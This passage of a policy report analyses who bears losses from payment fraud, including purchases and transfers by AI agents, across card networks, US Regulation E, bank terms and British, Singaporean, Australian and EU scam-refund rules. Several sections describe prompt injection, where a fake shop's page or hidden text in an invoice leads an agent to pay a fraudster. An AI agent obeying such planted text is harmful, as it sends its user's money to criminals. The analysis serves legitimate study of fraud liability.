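AI agent providers have no equivalent of MATCH for the fraudsters they ban. Anthropic voluntarily shared what it knew about the dating-app studio with some other companies, but no rule required the next provider to check. MATCH works because opening a merchant account takes a legal name, a bank account and usually some paperwork. A list of banned AI customers would be much weaker if a reseller could open thousands of accounts under false identities.

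Even in the card system, determined scam operators get around the list. Recorded Future linked more than 3,600 merchant accounts to scam websites in 2025 and concluded that the operators probably had efficient ways to get new ones. Some processors have also failed to keep scams out. In 2020 First Data, one of the largest, agreed to pay about $40 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had processed payments for scams and ignored warnings. An acquirer earns fees on a fraudulent merchant's sales until the chargebacks arrive, which may take months.

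The appeal process is the weak point for honest merchants. Mastercard does not check whether an acquirer was right to list a merchant, and in most cases only the acquirer that made the entry can correct it. The network can penalize an acquirer for failing to list a bad merchant, whereas a wrongful listing mainly hurts the acquirer's former customer. These incentives are likely to produce too many listings, but it is hard to say how many are wrongful because Mastercard doesn't publish an error rate.

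Visa's ratio also hurts honest merchants. A dispute counts toward it even if the merchant wins, but not if the merchant settles it through certain early-refund services, according to Redo's *Visa VAMP thresholds for 2026, and what they mean for Shopify merchants* (2026). A shop close to the threshold may therefore do better to refund a customer who is lying than to contest the dispute and win.

### Honest purchases declined

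Issuers wrongly decline purchases far more often than merchants lose their accounts. The research firm Javelin estimated in 2015 that American issuers wrongly declined $118 billion of purchases a year, about 13 times the $9 billion then lost to card fraud. Companies that sell fraud detection often quote this figure. It relies on cardholders' reports and measures the value of the declined purchases rather than the harm, which may be only a minute's delay if the customer pays with another card.

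*Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction*, a 2017 paper by Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, reported that only about one in five transactions that banks flagged was fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had had a valid purchase declined in the past year. Fraud is so rare that even a good detector flags more honest purchases than fraudulent ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 purchases are fraudulent. A model that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags just 0.32 percent of the honest purchases will stop about 320 honest purchases, or four for every fraudulent one it catches.

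Giving the model a richer history of each card reduced false positives by 54 percent on a large bank's data. This was possible because the bank eventually found out which purchases were fraudulent. An agent provider that suspends an account for suspicious messages may never learn whether it was right, so it has much less data to train on. A mistaken suspension may also harm the customer more than a declined purchase, particularly if a business depends on the agent.

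### When the shopper is an agent

Agents can lead a card issuer to flag legitimate purchases as fraud and to miss real fraud. An agent may buy at four in the morning from a shop its user has never visited, which looks like theft, while a hijacked agent may use the customer's own device and valid credentials. *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Faulkner, 2026), written by the head of the fraud-prevention company Darwinium, reports that the banks working with the company cannot reliably tell an agent from its human user. Darwinium has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a remedy, but the claim is plausible.

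Card networks and technology companies have responded with ways to identify agents and record what their users approved.

| System | What the user approves | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | A card for the agent, with limits on its use | A token specific to the agent, and the user's instructions |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A card for a registered agent | A token that marks the purchase as an agent's |
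| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | An exact basket, or limits set in advance | Signed statements called mandates |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | A purchase from a particular seller | A token limited by seller, amount and time |

A token is a substitute for the card number. If a criminal steals one that works only at a single shop and up to $200, the possible loss is small. Visa also has a protocol that lets an agent sign its requests to a merchant's website, so the merchant can tell it from an unknown bot.

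Google's protocol produces the most detailed evidence of consent. When the user is present, she signs a cart mandate that lists the items and the price. When she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs an intent mandate with conditions, such as "white running shoes, size 8, under $120". A separate payment mandate shows the network and the issuer that an agent took part and whether the user was present. The signatures let a bank check afterward that nobody has altered the terms.

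But a signature doesn't show that the agent chose well. Suppose a fake shop plants text on its page that persuades the agent to buy its $115 shoes. The purchase meets every condition in the intent mandate, and the record will correctly show that the user authorized it. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in purchases by agents, describes this as a failure that crosses layers, in which prompt injection corrupts the agent's reasoning and the payment system then carries out the result. The survey also found in early 2026 that Google's protocol had no widely adopted reference implementation, so its value as evidence was still mostly theoretical.

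The buyer of those shoes still has a good remedy if she paid by card. She can dispute the purchase because the shoes never arrived, whether a person or an agent placed the order. The networks also allow disputes over goods that don't match their description and refunds that a merchant promised but never paid. For ordinary shopping, these rules will probably matter more than the rules on authorization, even though much of the fear about agents concerns authorization.

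Chargebacks don't help when the merchant has done nothing wrong. When a shopping agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, a real shop delivered them at the advertised price. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a purchase is unauthorized only if the buyer had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A user who gave the agent her card and then received the eggs would have trouble meeting either condition. The merchant shouldn't have to pay, and the issuer had no way to know anything was wrong. That leaves the user or the agent provider to bear the loss, and the chargeback system gives banks no way to recover money from the provider.

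As of late 2026, the networks appear to apply their ordinary dispute rules to agents' purchases and to have no category for an agent that misunderstood or was tricked. Recorded Future called liability for such purchases "operationally ambiguous" and expected banks and merchants to absorb higher losses until controls improved. It also expected investigations to cost issuers more, even where liability is clear, because issuers must work out whether the user, the agent or an intruder made the decision.

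Fraud professionals disagree on who should pay when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Faulkner cites a Darwinium survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in which 39 percent would hold the AI provider responsible, 20 percent the customer, 14 percent the merchant and 11 percent the bank. Many of the respondents presumably work for banks or merchants, so it is not surprising that most would hold someone else responsible.

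Some agents pay without cards. Mao and colleagues describe x402, a protocol started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, in which a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. This suits charges of a fraction of a cent for data. But blockchain payments are generally irreversible, and there is no card issuer to refund a defrauded buyer. Other protocols hold the money in escrow, and a third party releases it once the seller has delivered. In one, the third party is another AI agent, which a fraudster could also try to trick.

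### Regulation E and the agent with a password

An agent can also log in to its user's bank account and transfer money directly. The main American rule for such transfers is Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and also covers debit cards. It limits a consumer's loss from unauthorized transfers according to how quickly she reports them. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card or password was stolen, she owes at most $50. After that she may owe up to $500. If she doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, she can be fully liable for later transfers that a report would have prevented.

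Suppose $3,000 disappears from a consumer's account. If a thief took it and she calls the bank the next day, she loses at most $50, but if she authorized the transfer, she may lose all $3,000. Her loss depends largely on whether the transfer was "unauthorized", which Regulation E defines as a transfer made by another person without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer.

An important exception applies to people the consumer has given access. According to the regulation's official commentary, a consumer who lets a relative or co-worker use her account is fully liable if that person exceeds her permission, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The commentary does not mention software, but a bank can argue that the consumer is liable for an AI agent's transfers too, either because the agent is like the co-worker or because it is simply a tool and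 its transfers are her own.

That argument is much weaker when a hacker steals the password from the agent provider, because the consumer gave access to the provider, not to the hacker. The commentary also bars banks from increasing a consumer's liability because she was negligent, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. The Act voids contract terms that waive the rights it gives consumers.

Liability is hardest to assign when the fraud uses prompt injection. If a swindler persuades a person to send money, Regulation E generally treats the transfer as authorized, though Britain requires banks to repay many such victims. If the law treats an agent's actions as its user's own, tricking the agent is like tricking the user, and she bears the loss. If planted text lets an outsider take control of the agent, the payment looks more like an unauthorized one made with a stolen password. A court could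 reasonably go either way, and might well distinguish an agent that paid a false invoice from one that hidden instructions took over.

Regulation E protects only consumers and excludes most wire transfers. A company whose agent pays a false invoice will usually have to rely on its contract with the bank and on commercial law. That law generally does not hold the bank liable if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that it and the company had agreed on.

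### What the banks' terms say

In November 2026 several large American banks changed their customer agreements to address who is responsible when a customer uses an AI agent. Wikitree's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026), a Korean news report that draws on American coverage, describes a new Section H in Citi's online terms. If a customer gives her login details to an outside company's agent, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorized by her. The same applies to anyone who gets the details from the agent, including a hacker. Citi accepts no duty to check whether a transfer matches her instructions, though the clause makes an exception for applicable law. PNC changed its terms on November 18, and Citizens reportedly emailed customers a similar warning.

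The clause adds less to Citi's general password rules than the headlines suggested. A version of Citi's *Terms & Conditions* without the section on agents already treats any access with a valid user ID and password as "duly authorized", whoever uses them. It also forbids customers to let anyone else use their codes and has them confirm that the bank's security is commercially reasonable. The section on agents applies the same position to agents more explicitly. Neither version can remove consumers' protections under federal law, but a customer who reads that she is responsible may never file a claim.

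Wells Fargo's terms, in force since November 24, are similar. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says requests from a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself sounds firmer. Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026) quotes it as treating an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". A customer who read only the summary might think the bank would consider each case individually.

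| What happened to the consumer's money | Regulation E | Citi's clause, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread her request and paid the wrong person | Probably her loss, until she tells the bank to cut off the agent | Her loss |
| A false invoice or planted text misled the agent | Unsettled | Her loss |
| A hacker stole her password from the agent provider | Strong case for the limits on her liability | Her loss |

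Banks have some good reasons for this. They didn't choose the agent, can't inspect it and don't get paid for it. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi said in October it did not allow outside agents to log in or make transactions. Bank of America wanted a person to approve money leaving an account, and was still working out who would be liable for payments an agent authorized. If agents get in anyway and the bank can't recognize them, the only part of the ban that still has any effect is a liability clause.

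Banks also have commercial reasons. Albu reports that banks had told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. Inteligencia (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes in *AI Agent Liability* that customers can use Citi's own agents without taking on the extra liability. A bank can fairly accept more risk for software it controls, but a customer who wants a competitor's agent must still give up protection that she would keep with the bank's.

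More seriously, these clauses place the loss on the party least able to prevent it. A customer can choose a reputable agent and set a spending limit, but she cannot repair the provider's security or see an injected instruction. The bank can delay an unusual transfer, and the provider can protect the password and require approval for new payees. Neither has much reason to spend money on these precautions if the customer bears the loss. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining the policies, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* found that lawyers expect litigation. Wikitree cites an assessment that no court or regulator appeared to have tested the banks' reading.

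### What the card system has that agent providers lack

Everyone who handles a card payment, including go-betweens, has a contract that leads back to the network. Companies such as Square sign up small sellers that have no acquirer of their own, and the networks hold each company's acquirer responsible for the company and its sellers. An agent provider could treat resellers the same way, by requiring them to identify their customers and pay for fraud those customers commit. But the provider can't sign contracts with the people its customers' agents contact.

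Every card purchase also generates a fee that banks can use to cover fraud. If one purchase in a thousand is a $200 fraud, fraud costs 20 cents per purchase, against fees of perhaps $5. An agent provider often charges a monthly subscription instead. At $20 a month, it could cover one $200 loss per thousand subscribers each month for 20 cents per subscriber, but one $20,000 loss would use up that month's subscription revenue from all thousand. A reimbursement duty could therefore be quite cheap for shopping errors and ruinous for investment scams, unless it had a cap or the provider could recover most of the money from others.

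Fraud is also harder for a provider to measure than for a card network. The network knows how many sales a merchant made and how many of them cardholders disputed. The provider can count the messages its model wrote, but nobody sends it a standard report when one of them was a lie. A fraud ratio for messages would mostly measure how hard the provider had looked for lies, so a careful provider would seem worse than a negligent one.

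An agent-specific token can link each purchase to the agent's provider. Visa could then calculate the same ratio for a provider as it does for an acquirer, dividing fraud reports and disputes on its agents' purchases by the total number of purchases they made. It could charge providers with unusually high ratios and use the money to compensate issuers and merchants for losses the agents caused. The network would have to separate an agent's mistakes from a merchant's failure to deliver, and set a minimum volume so that a new provider wasn't charged because of a dozen bad sales. Providers would also have to agree to join, most likely as a condition of getting tokens.

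This would cover agents that buy things with cards, but not agents that deceive strangers or those that log in to a bank with their user's password and leave no token. Banks could help close the second gap by giving outside agents a limited, revocable way to make payments and reserving their harshest terms for customers who hand over a password anyway.

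## Repaying victims of tricked payments: Britain, Singapore, Australia and the EU

Bank transfers have no equivalent of the chargeback. A shopper who pays a fake shop by transfer can ask her bank to recall the money, but the fraudster may already have moved it through several accounts. American law usually leaves the loss with her if she made the transfer herself. British banks have had to repay most such victims since October 2024, while Singapore, Australia and the European Union have chosen other ways to divide the losses. All four jurisdictions designed their rules for human payers, so it is often unclear how the rules apply when an outsider deceives an AI agent.

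### When the victim sends the money

In a push payment, the payer instructs her bank to send money to another account. In authorized push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster deceives her into giving that instruction. The fraudster may mislead her about who owns the account, for example by posing as her builder and emailing her a change of bank details. In other cases, she knows whose account it is but is misled about what the money is for, as in a fake investment.

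British banks already had to refund payments that a customer had not authorized. For APP fraud, many followed a voluntary code, with uneven results. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, puts British consumers' losses to APP fraud at £460 million in 2023. Companies that had signed the code repaid 68 percent of their customers' losses that year, compared with 17 percent for companies that had not, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee.

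### Britain's rule

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the mandatory rule that replaced this arrangement. The rule protects individuals, small charities and microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten staff and a modest turnover). It covers transfers between British accounts through Faster Payments, which carries most of them, or CHAPS, which people use for large sums such as the price of a house. It excludes international transfers, cryptocurrency payments, and disputes with genuine suppliers over late or shoddy work.

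A victim must claim within 13 months of her last payment to the fraudster. Her own bank decides whether to repay her, normally within five business days, or up to 35 if it needs more information. It may deduct £100, and it need not repay more than £85,000. The Payment Systems Regulator (2023) first set the cap at £415,000 but lowered it shortly before the rule took effect, partly to protect payment companies' finances. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) estimated that the lower cap would allow full repayment in 99.8 percent of cases, which accounted for 90 percent of the money lost.

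The victim's bank then collects half the cost from the bank that received the money. Suppose a fraudster takes £2,000 from her. If her bank deducts £100, she gets £1,900 and each bank pays £950. If her bank waives the deduction, she gets the full £2,000, but the receiving bank still owes only £950, so her bank pays £1,050.

The regulator made receiving banks pay because they provide the accounts that fraudsters use. Before the rule, they generally paid nothing. But an equal split gives each bank a weaker incentive to prevent fraud than full liability would. Suppose a security check costs £60 for every £100 of fraud it prevents. A bank liable for the whole loss would install it, but a bank liable for half would not, because it would save only £50.

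A bank can refuse to repay a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. The regulator expects customers to pay attention to specific warnings, report a scam promptly, answer reasonable questions and agree to a police report. To refuse a claim for gross negligence, the bank must prove that the customer was seriously careless about one of these. A standard pop-up before every payment doesn't count as a specific warning, because the warning must indicate how likely that particular payment is to be a scam. Banks may not refuse a claim for gross negligence, or deduct the £100, if the customer's circumstances made her especially vulnerable to the scam.

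A customer who is refused repayment can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles complaints. She can also sue, because the regulator required banks to include a right to repayment in their contracts. The American banks that changed their terms in November 2026 used theirs for nearly the opposite purpose.

### The first eighteen months

By March 31, 2026, customers had made about 438,300 claims, of which around 301,500 qualified for repayment, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Banks had repaid 88 percent of the money lost in the qualifying claims, a total of £316 million, or about £1,050 per claim. They settled 82 percent of claims within five business days.

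The 88 percent figure excludes almost a third of claims, which the banks judged to be outside the rule. When Frontier Economics counted all confirmed APP fraud, it found that the share of losses repaid had risen from 54 to 65 percent.

The rule also seems to have reduced fraud. Frontier Economics estimated that monthly losses over Faster Payments in the first year were about 21 percent below their 2023 average, a fall of £73 million a year. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, replied that APP fraud had risen by 19 percent in 2025. Both figures can be right, because Frontier Economics counted scams by the date of the payment and UK Finance counts them by the date the bank closed the claim. UK Finance's 2025 total therefore includes many older scams. It also includes business and international payments.

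UK Finance has a point about slow scams. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluation counted only scams that victims reported within three months. Victims of investment scams take up to 18 months on average to report them, according to a company that represents such victims, so the evaluation can't show whether those scams became rarer. Romance scams, which the dating-app studio used Claude for, are slow too.

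The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no control group. The best evidence that it caused the fall comes from receiving banks, whose incentives changed most. Rates of incoming fraud fell by between 52 and 94 percent at the five companies where they had been highest, and by at most 23 percent at the five where they had been lowest. The tendency of unusually bad figures to improve on their own is unlikely to explain such a large fall at all five of the worst companies.

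Frontier Economics compared this benefit with the cost to banks. Repayments hardly affect the comparison, because banks repaid a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud, which left the total they repaid unchanged.

| Yearly effect | £ million |
|---|---|
| Less fraud of the kind the rule covers | +73 |
| Banks' extra spending on prevention and claims | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
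| Scams not yet reported, if they fell at the same rate | +18 |
| Growth in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both assumptions** | **−4 to +8** |

The last line may be too pessimistic, since fraud would probably have grown without the rule, and the figures don't include the distress that victims were spared. The last line also leaves out scams through cryptocurrency exchanges, which grew from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. These scams were already growing before the rule, so nobody knows how much of the increase the rule caused. Still, many people interviewed for the evaluation believed that fraudsters had moved to payments that banks do not have to repay.

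### Delayed payments, closed accounts and careless customers

The comparison also omits the harm to honest customers whose payments are delayed or blocked. Since late October 2024, British law has let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days, and banks have added warnings and checks of their own. Frontier Economics found that these controls had made some payments slower or harder, mainly cryptocurrency purchases, international transfers and payments by people who seemed vulnerable. It found limited evidence of wider harm, and use of Faster Payments kept growing each year. But someone whose bank delays her rent payment is still likely to use bank transfers next month, so growth in their use is a poor measure of how many honest payments banks stopped by mistake. The estimated net benefit is £29 million at most, so even a modest cost per customer could cancel it out.

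There is less evidence about closed accounts. Some people told the evaluators that banks might stop serving riskier customers, but the summary report gives no estimate of how many accounts banks have closed for this reason. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) says there is no evidence that payment companies have left the market because of the rule. The burden is uneven, though, and for one company the increase in repayments came to 2.6 percent of its revenue.

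The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) reports that many companies predicted customers would become careless once they knew they would get their money back, a problem economists call moral hazard. There is little sign of this so far. Banks have rejected only about 3 percent of claims for lack of caution, and that share has recently fallen. In the regulator's survey of more than 1,500 adults, victims who got their money back said they had become more vigilant, according to FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*.

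Several problems weaken this evidence. Banks told the evaluators that the caution exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless, so a low rejection rate may partly reflect the burden of proof. People are also poor judges of their own vigilance. In January 2025 only 24 percent of consumers had heard of the rule, so most could not have relaxed because of it. Consumers could still become more careless as more of them learn about the rule.

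Moral hazard might also be greater with agents. Being scammed is unpleasant even if the victim is repaid, but someone whose agent is scammed may only notice a wrong entry on a bank statement. Her main precaution is a setting she chooses once, such as whether the agent needs approval to pay a new recipient. If she expects to be repaid either way, she has less reason to put up with the approval requests.

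The caution exception gives banks a lot of discretion. One company used it to reject more than a quarter of its claims, while others never used it. Overall repayment rates ranged from 21 to 94 percent across companies, although some of that variation comes from how they record cases and how many of their customers' losses the rule doesn't cover.

### An invoice with hidden instructions

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical case that tests these rules. A very small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to the fraudster. The owner did not approve this particular payment, and she might have seen nothing wrong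 even if she had opened the invoice.

British law offers her two possible routes to a refund. If the invoice was for £900, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Unauthorized payment | APP fraud | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner gets back | £900, or slightly less | £800 to £900 | Nothing |
| Her bank pays | The whole refund | £400 to £500 | Nothing |
| Receiving bank pays | Nothing | £400 | Nothing |
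| Agent provider pays | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless she has a claim under its contract |

**Unauthorized payment.** Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. A payer can consent in advance, without approving each payment separately. The bank will therefore argue that the agent's owner consented when she told it to pay her invoices. She can reply that she agreed to pay her suppliers, not whoever a hidden instruction named.

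As Abbasova points out, permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose recipients. If the owner had told the agent to pay only saved accounts, she would have a good argument that this payment went beyond her consent. Even if the hidden text overrode her instruction, the instruction would still be evidence of what she had agreed to. If she had written only "pay our invoices", the bank's argument would be stronger.

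The bank, however, normally can't see what she told the agent, only a valid login and a payment order. British law does not treat a record of valid credentials as sufficient proof that the customer authorized a payment, which helps her. But if she gave the agent her password against the bank's terms, the bank may argue that she was grossly negligent. Gross negligence can make a customer liable for the whole loss even when the payment was unauthorized.

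The business is small enough for the repayment rule on authorised push payment (APP) fraud to protect it. But the regulator's guidance describes a fraudster who manipulates, deceives or persuades a consumer, and the Payment Systems Regulator refers to a customer who "has been deceived into granting that authorisation". The owner gave her authorisation when she set up the agent, before the fraudster was involved, and the fraudster later deceived only the software.

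She has two good replies. The regulator says the rule covers all types of APP fraud, whatever the method. And if the bank treats the agent's payment as hers to show that she authorized it, it should also have to treat the agent's mistake as hers. She would then get a refund whether the payment counted as unauthorized or as authorized but induced by fraud. But a court might not require this consistency, because the two sets of rules are worded differently. It could find that she authorized the payment by delegating the decision, yet deny her a refund for fraud because nobody had deceived her personally.

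As under Regulation E, the outcome might depend on whether the agent relied on visible false details in an invoice or followed hidden instructions. The first case would resemble ordinary invoice fraud, which also deceives people. But it would be odd to protect the owner from a lie she might have noticed but not from one she couldn't see.

The rule expects a customer to pay attention when her bank warns her that a payment is probably a scam. But if the warning appears on a screen that only her agent sees, the agent may dismiss it without telling her. The bank could argue that she was grossly negligent to let an agent handle warnings, but that would be hard to prove if the bank had allowed agents. Sending the warning to the customer's phone would largely avoid the dispute and might stop the payment, though it would also interrupt her when a payment is genuine.

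Neither route ordinarily makes the agent provider pay. A possible exception under the first route is a provider licensed to start payments from customers' accounts at other banks. If an unauthorized payment goes through such a provider and the provider is responsible, the customer's bank refunds her first and can then recover the money from the provider. A provider that logs in with the owner's password would be outside this arrangement, although its method is riskier.

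Britain could require the provider to split repayments for APP fraud equally with the sending and receiving banks. On an £800 refund, each company would pay about £267. But each would then save only a third of any loss it prevented, so even fewer precautions would be worth their cost to the company that took them. An equal split would also ignore differences in what each company can do to prevent fraud. The provider can screen invoices for hidden text, while the sending bank can hold a first payment to a new account.

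The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) plans to hold a consultation in December 2026 and make a decision in May 2027. Its roadmap lists topics such as customer caution, investment scams and data on the platforms that fraudsters use, but not payments by AI agents. The regulator has left room to change the list.

### Three other ways to divide the loss

Singapore and Australia make companies pay only if they broke a duty. In the EU, banks refund victims and can recover money from online platforms.

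| | Status in December 2026 | Who pays the victim | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | In force since October 2024 | Sending and receiving banks, half each | Repayment; the regulator can also fine |
| Singapore | In force since December 2024 | The bank if it broke a duty; if not, the telecom company if it did | Repayment |
| Australia | Most duties start on March 31, 2027 | Companies that broke a duty, in equal shares (proposed) | Penalties of up to A$50 million |
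| EU | Political agreement in November 2025; application comes later | The bank in certain cases; a platform that ignored a warning then owes the bank | Repayment; national authorities can also fine banks |

### Singapore: the bank first, then the telecom company

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a bank or another genuine organization and steals login details through a fake website. Banks must wait 12 hours before allowing risky activities on a newly registered device, send customers real-time alerts, and let them report fraud and freeze their accounts at any hour. Telecom companies must block text messages that use an organization's name but come from unapproved senders, and filter out messages containing known malicious links.

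*Ensuring Government's Shared Responsibility Framework for Equitable Sharing of Losses* (2023), on the website of Singapore's Leader of the Opposition, records a minister's explanation of the "waterfall" that decides who pays. If the bank broke any of its duties, it repays the victim's whole loss. If only the telecom company did, it pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss.

If a customer loses S$10,000 after the bank and the telecom company both broke a duty, the bank pays all of it. The victim therefore doesn't have to argue over how much each company owes, and the bank has a strong reason to comply. But a telecom company has less reason to improve its filters if it expects banks to be at fault in most cases.

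Like the chip-card rule, the duties are specific enough for an outsider to check. After a public consultation, the authorities added a duty to watch for accounts being emptied quickly. According to Tham (2024) in the *Straits Times*, it applies when more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves an account within a day, and the bank must then block a suspicious transfer or hold it for 24 hours. A customer with S$60,000 who spends S$31,000 on a used car could meet that threshold.

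The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) acknowledges that these holds have inconvenienced honest customers and that many of the transactions banks flag turn out to be legitimate. According to the same reply, victims made or authorized the transfer themselves in 79 percent of scam cases in the first half of 2025. The framework excludes those cases and scams in which malicious software takes over the victim's phone.

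The owner in the RUSI example would therefore get nothing in Singapore. The fraudster did not steal her login details, and the bank can say that she authorized the payment. MariBank, a Singaporean digital bank, also tells customers that the framework does not cover accounts used for business. If a consumer's AI agent typed the user's password into a fake bank website, the case would be closer to ordinary phishing, though a bank could still object that the website had deceived only the agent.

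An agent provider has no duties under the framework, so the waterfall never makes it pay. Singapore could add providers to the waterfall, but a provider placed after the bank and the telecom company would pay only if both had met their duties, however careless the provider had been.

Singapore's government has since looked beyond banks and telecom companies for ways to stop scams. A bill described in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *First reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) would make it easier for the police and service providers to share information about scams. It would also strengthen the system for limiting the services available to people the authorities have identified, and create offenses for misusing online accounts. These measures could help a provider recognize a fraudster another company has already caught, but they would not repay victims.

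### Australia: duties for everyone in the chain

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers banks, telecom companies and digital platforms, including for scams in which the victim sends the money herself. Parliament passed the main law in 2025, and the government brought the three industries under it in May 2026. Companies had to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which will handle disputes, by September 1, 2026. Most of the other duties begin on March 31, 2027, according to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page from ASIC, the regulator responsible for banks. Rules on sharing information about scams are due by the end of 2027.

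Each company must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), a draft code would require banks to check that the recipient's name matches the account, warn customers about specific risks and limit payments likely to be scams. For platforms, the Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) describes identity checks on new users and advertisers, and reviews of advertisements before publication.

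Unlike the British rule, the draft code also requires a bank to undo a freeze as soon as practicable if what it froze turns out not to be a scam. This doesn't compensate the customer, but it gives her a rule to cite. The Treasury also asked whether small businesses that depend on platforms needed more protection from mistaken blocks.

Under the Australian government's proposals, companies would automatically repay a verified loss below A$3,000. Companies that broke a duty would split larger losses equally. Suppose a woman sees a fake advertisement on a social network, exchanges text messages with the seller and transfers A$12,000. If her bank and the social network both broke a duty, each would pay A$6,000, or A$4,000 if the telecom company had broken one too. If all three had complied, she would bear the loss. In exceptional cases the companies could split a loss unequally, for instance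 if they all agreed that one had played a larger part.

Equal shares are crude, but investigating who was more at fault could easily cost more than A$12,000. The automatic payment is justified in the same way, since fully investigating a loss of A$400 would be wasteful. Automatic payment could encourage some false claims, and the government asked for views on whether customers should bear a small part of each loss.

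The maximum penalty in Australia is A$50 million (Australian Treasury, 2025), much larger than most repayments. Regulators there had already begun to punish banks under older laws. Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* reports an A$35 million penalty against a retail bank for failures in scam prevention.

The framework is also broader than Britain's rule because it defines a scam as a direct or indirect attempt to engage a consumer through deception, whether or not it succeeds, and protects small businesses as well as individuals. Sending a false invoice to an agent could be an indirect attempt to engage its owner. But a court or the complaints authority would have to decide whether a fraudster "engages" someone who never sees the message.

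Whether the provider itself has duties depends on what its product does. The designated digital platforms are social media, instant messaging and internet search services. An agent that only reads and pays invoices is none of these. An agent that writes to strangers through somebody else's app isn't a messaging service either.

A chatbot that searches the web is a harder case. According to RUSI, the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT had included websites imitating the closed shoe retailer Russell & Bromley in answers to shoppers. A conventional search engine could make the same mistake. The Australian Treasury's draft *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2025* defined the category as services that search the internet broadly and excluded those that only compare prices. Under that definition, a general chatbot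 with web search might qualify, but a specialized shopping agent might not.

The final version, the Federal Register of Legislation's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* (2026), calls the category "internet search service" instead of "internet search engine service". The new name may make it easier to include chatbots, but it doesn't settle whether they are covered. Small providers would be exempt either way, because the draft rules apply only to platforms that have at least 200,000 Australian users in an average month and pass a revenue test, which counts the global revenue of multinational groups.

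Leaving providers out could also affect how much other companies repay victims. HSF Kramer notes that the proposed guidelines for dividing losses will not take account of companies outside the framework. If a bank skipped a required check and an agent provider ignored a known security flaw, the bank would pay as though the provider had done nothing wrong. If only the provider had been careless, the customer would have no claim under the framework.

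Australia could add agent providers more easily than Britain or Singapore, because a minister can add industries without a new act of Parliament. The Australian Treasury (2024) said that the government would consider further sectors as scam methods changed. The government would have to decide whom agent providers owe duties to. The draft rules limit a bank's duties to its own customers and people who send money to it or receive money from it. Lawyers had worried that the original wording might make banks responsible to everyone. An agent provider would need a different limit, such as people who received messages from its agent.

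### The EU: platforms that ignore a warning

The European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a political agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. A transition period follows formal adoption, so the rules are unlikely to bind banks or platforms before the second half of 2027.

The regulation will require a bank to refund a customer who sent money because a fraudster posed as that bank, provided she reports the fraud to the police and tells the bank. The British rule is broader because it applies no matter whom the fraudster poses as. Under the regulation, a bank will also be liable if it failed to use required protections, such as checking the recipient's name against the account number.

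The new element is that an online platform must compensate a bank that has repaid a customer if the platform knew about the fraudulent content from a report and did not remove it. Suppose a bank reports a fake version of its customer-service page to the social network hosting it. The network leaves the page up, and a week later a customer follows its instructions and loses €5,000. The bank refunds her and can recover the money from the network. If the network had removed the page promptly, the bank would bear any loss.

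This rule requires platforms to act on notice and makes them pay if they don't. They don't have to inspect everything their users post, and victims don't have to work out which company to sue. Banks are well placed to give notice because they see the same scam in many customers' complaints. But like the hosting company in Hamdani's example, a platform loses little by removing an honest post, so it has reason to remove whatever a bank reports.

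A bank can recover money from the platform only if it has repaid the victim first. If someone loses her savings to a fake investment advertised on the platform and her bank has no duty to refund her, the platform may owe nothing either, even if it ignored repeated warnings about the advertisement. Victims could therefore bear many of the largest losses.

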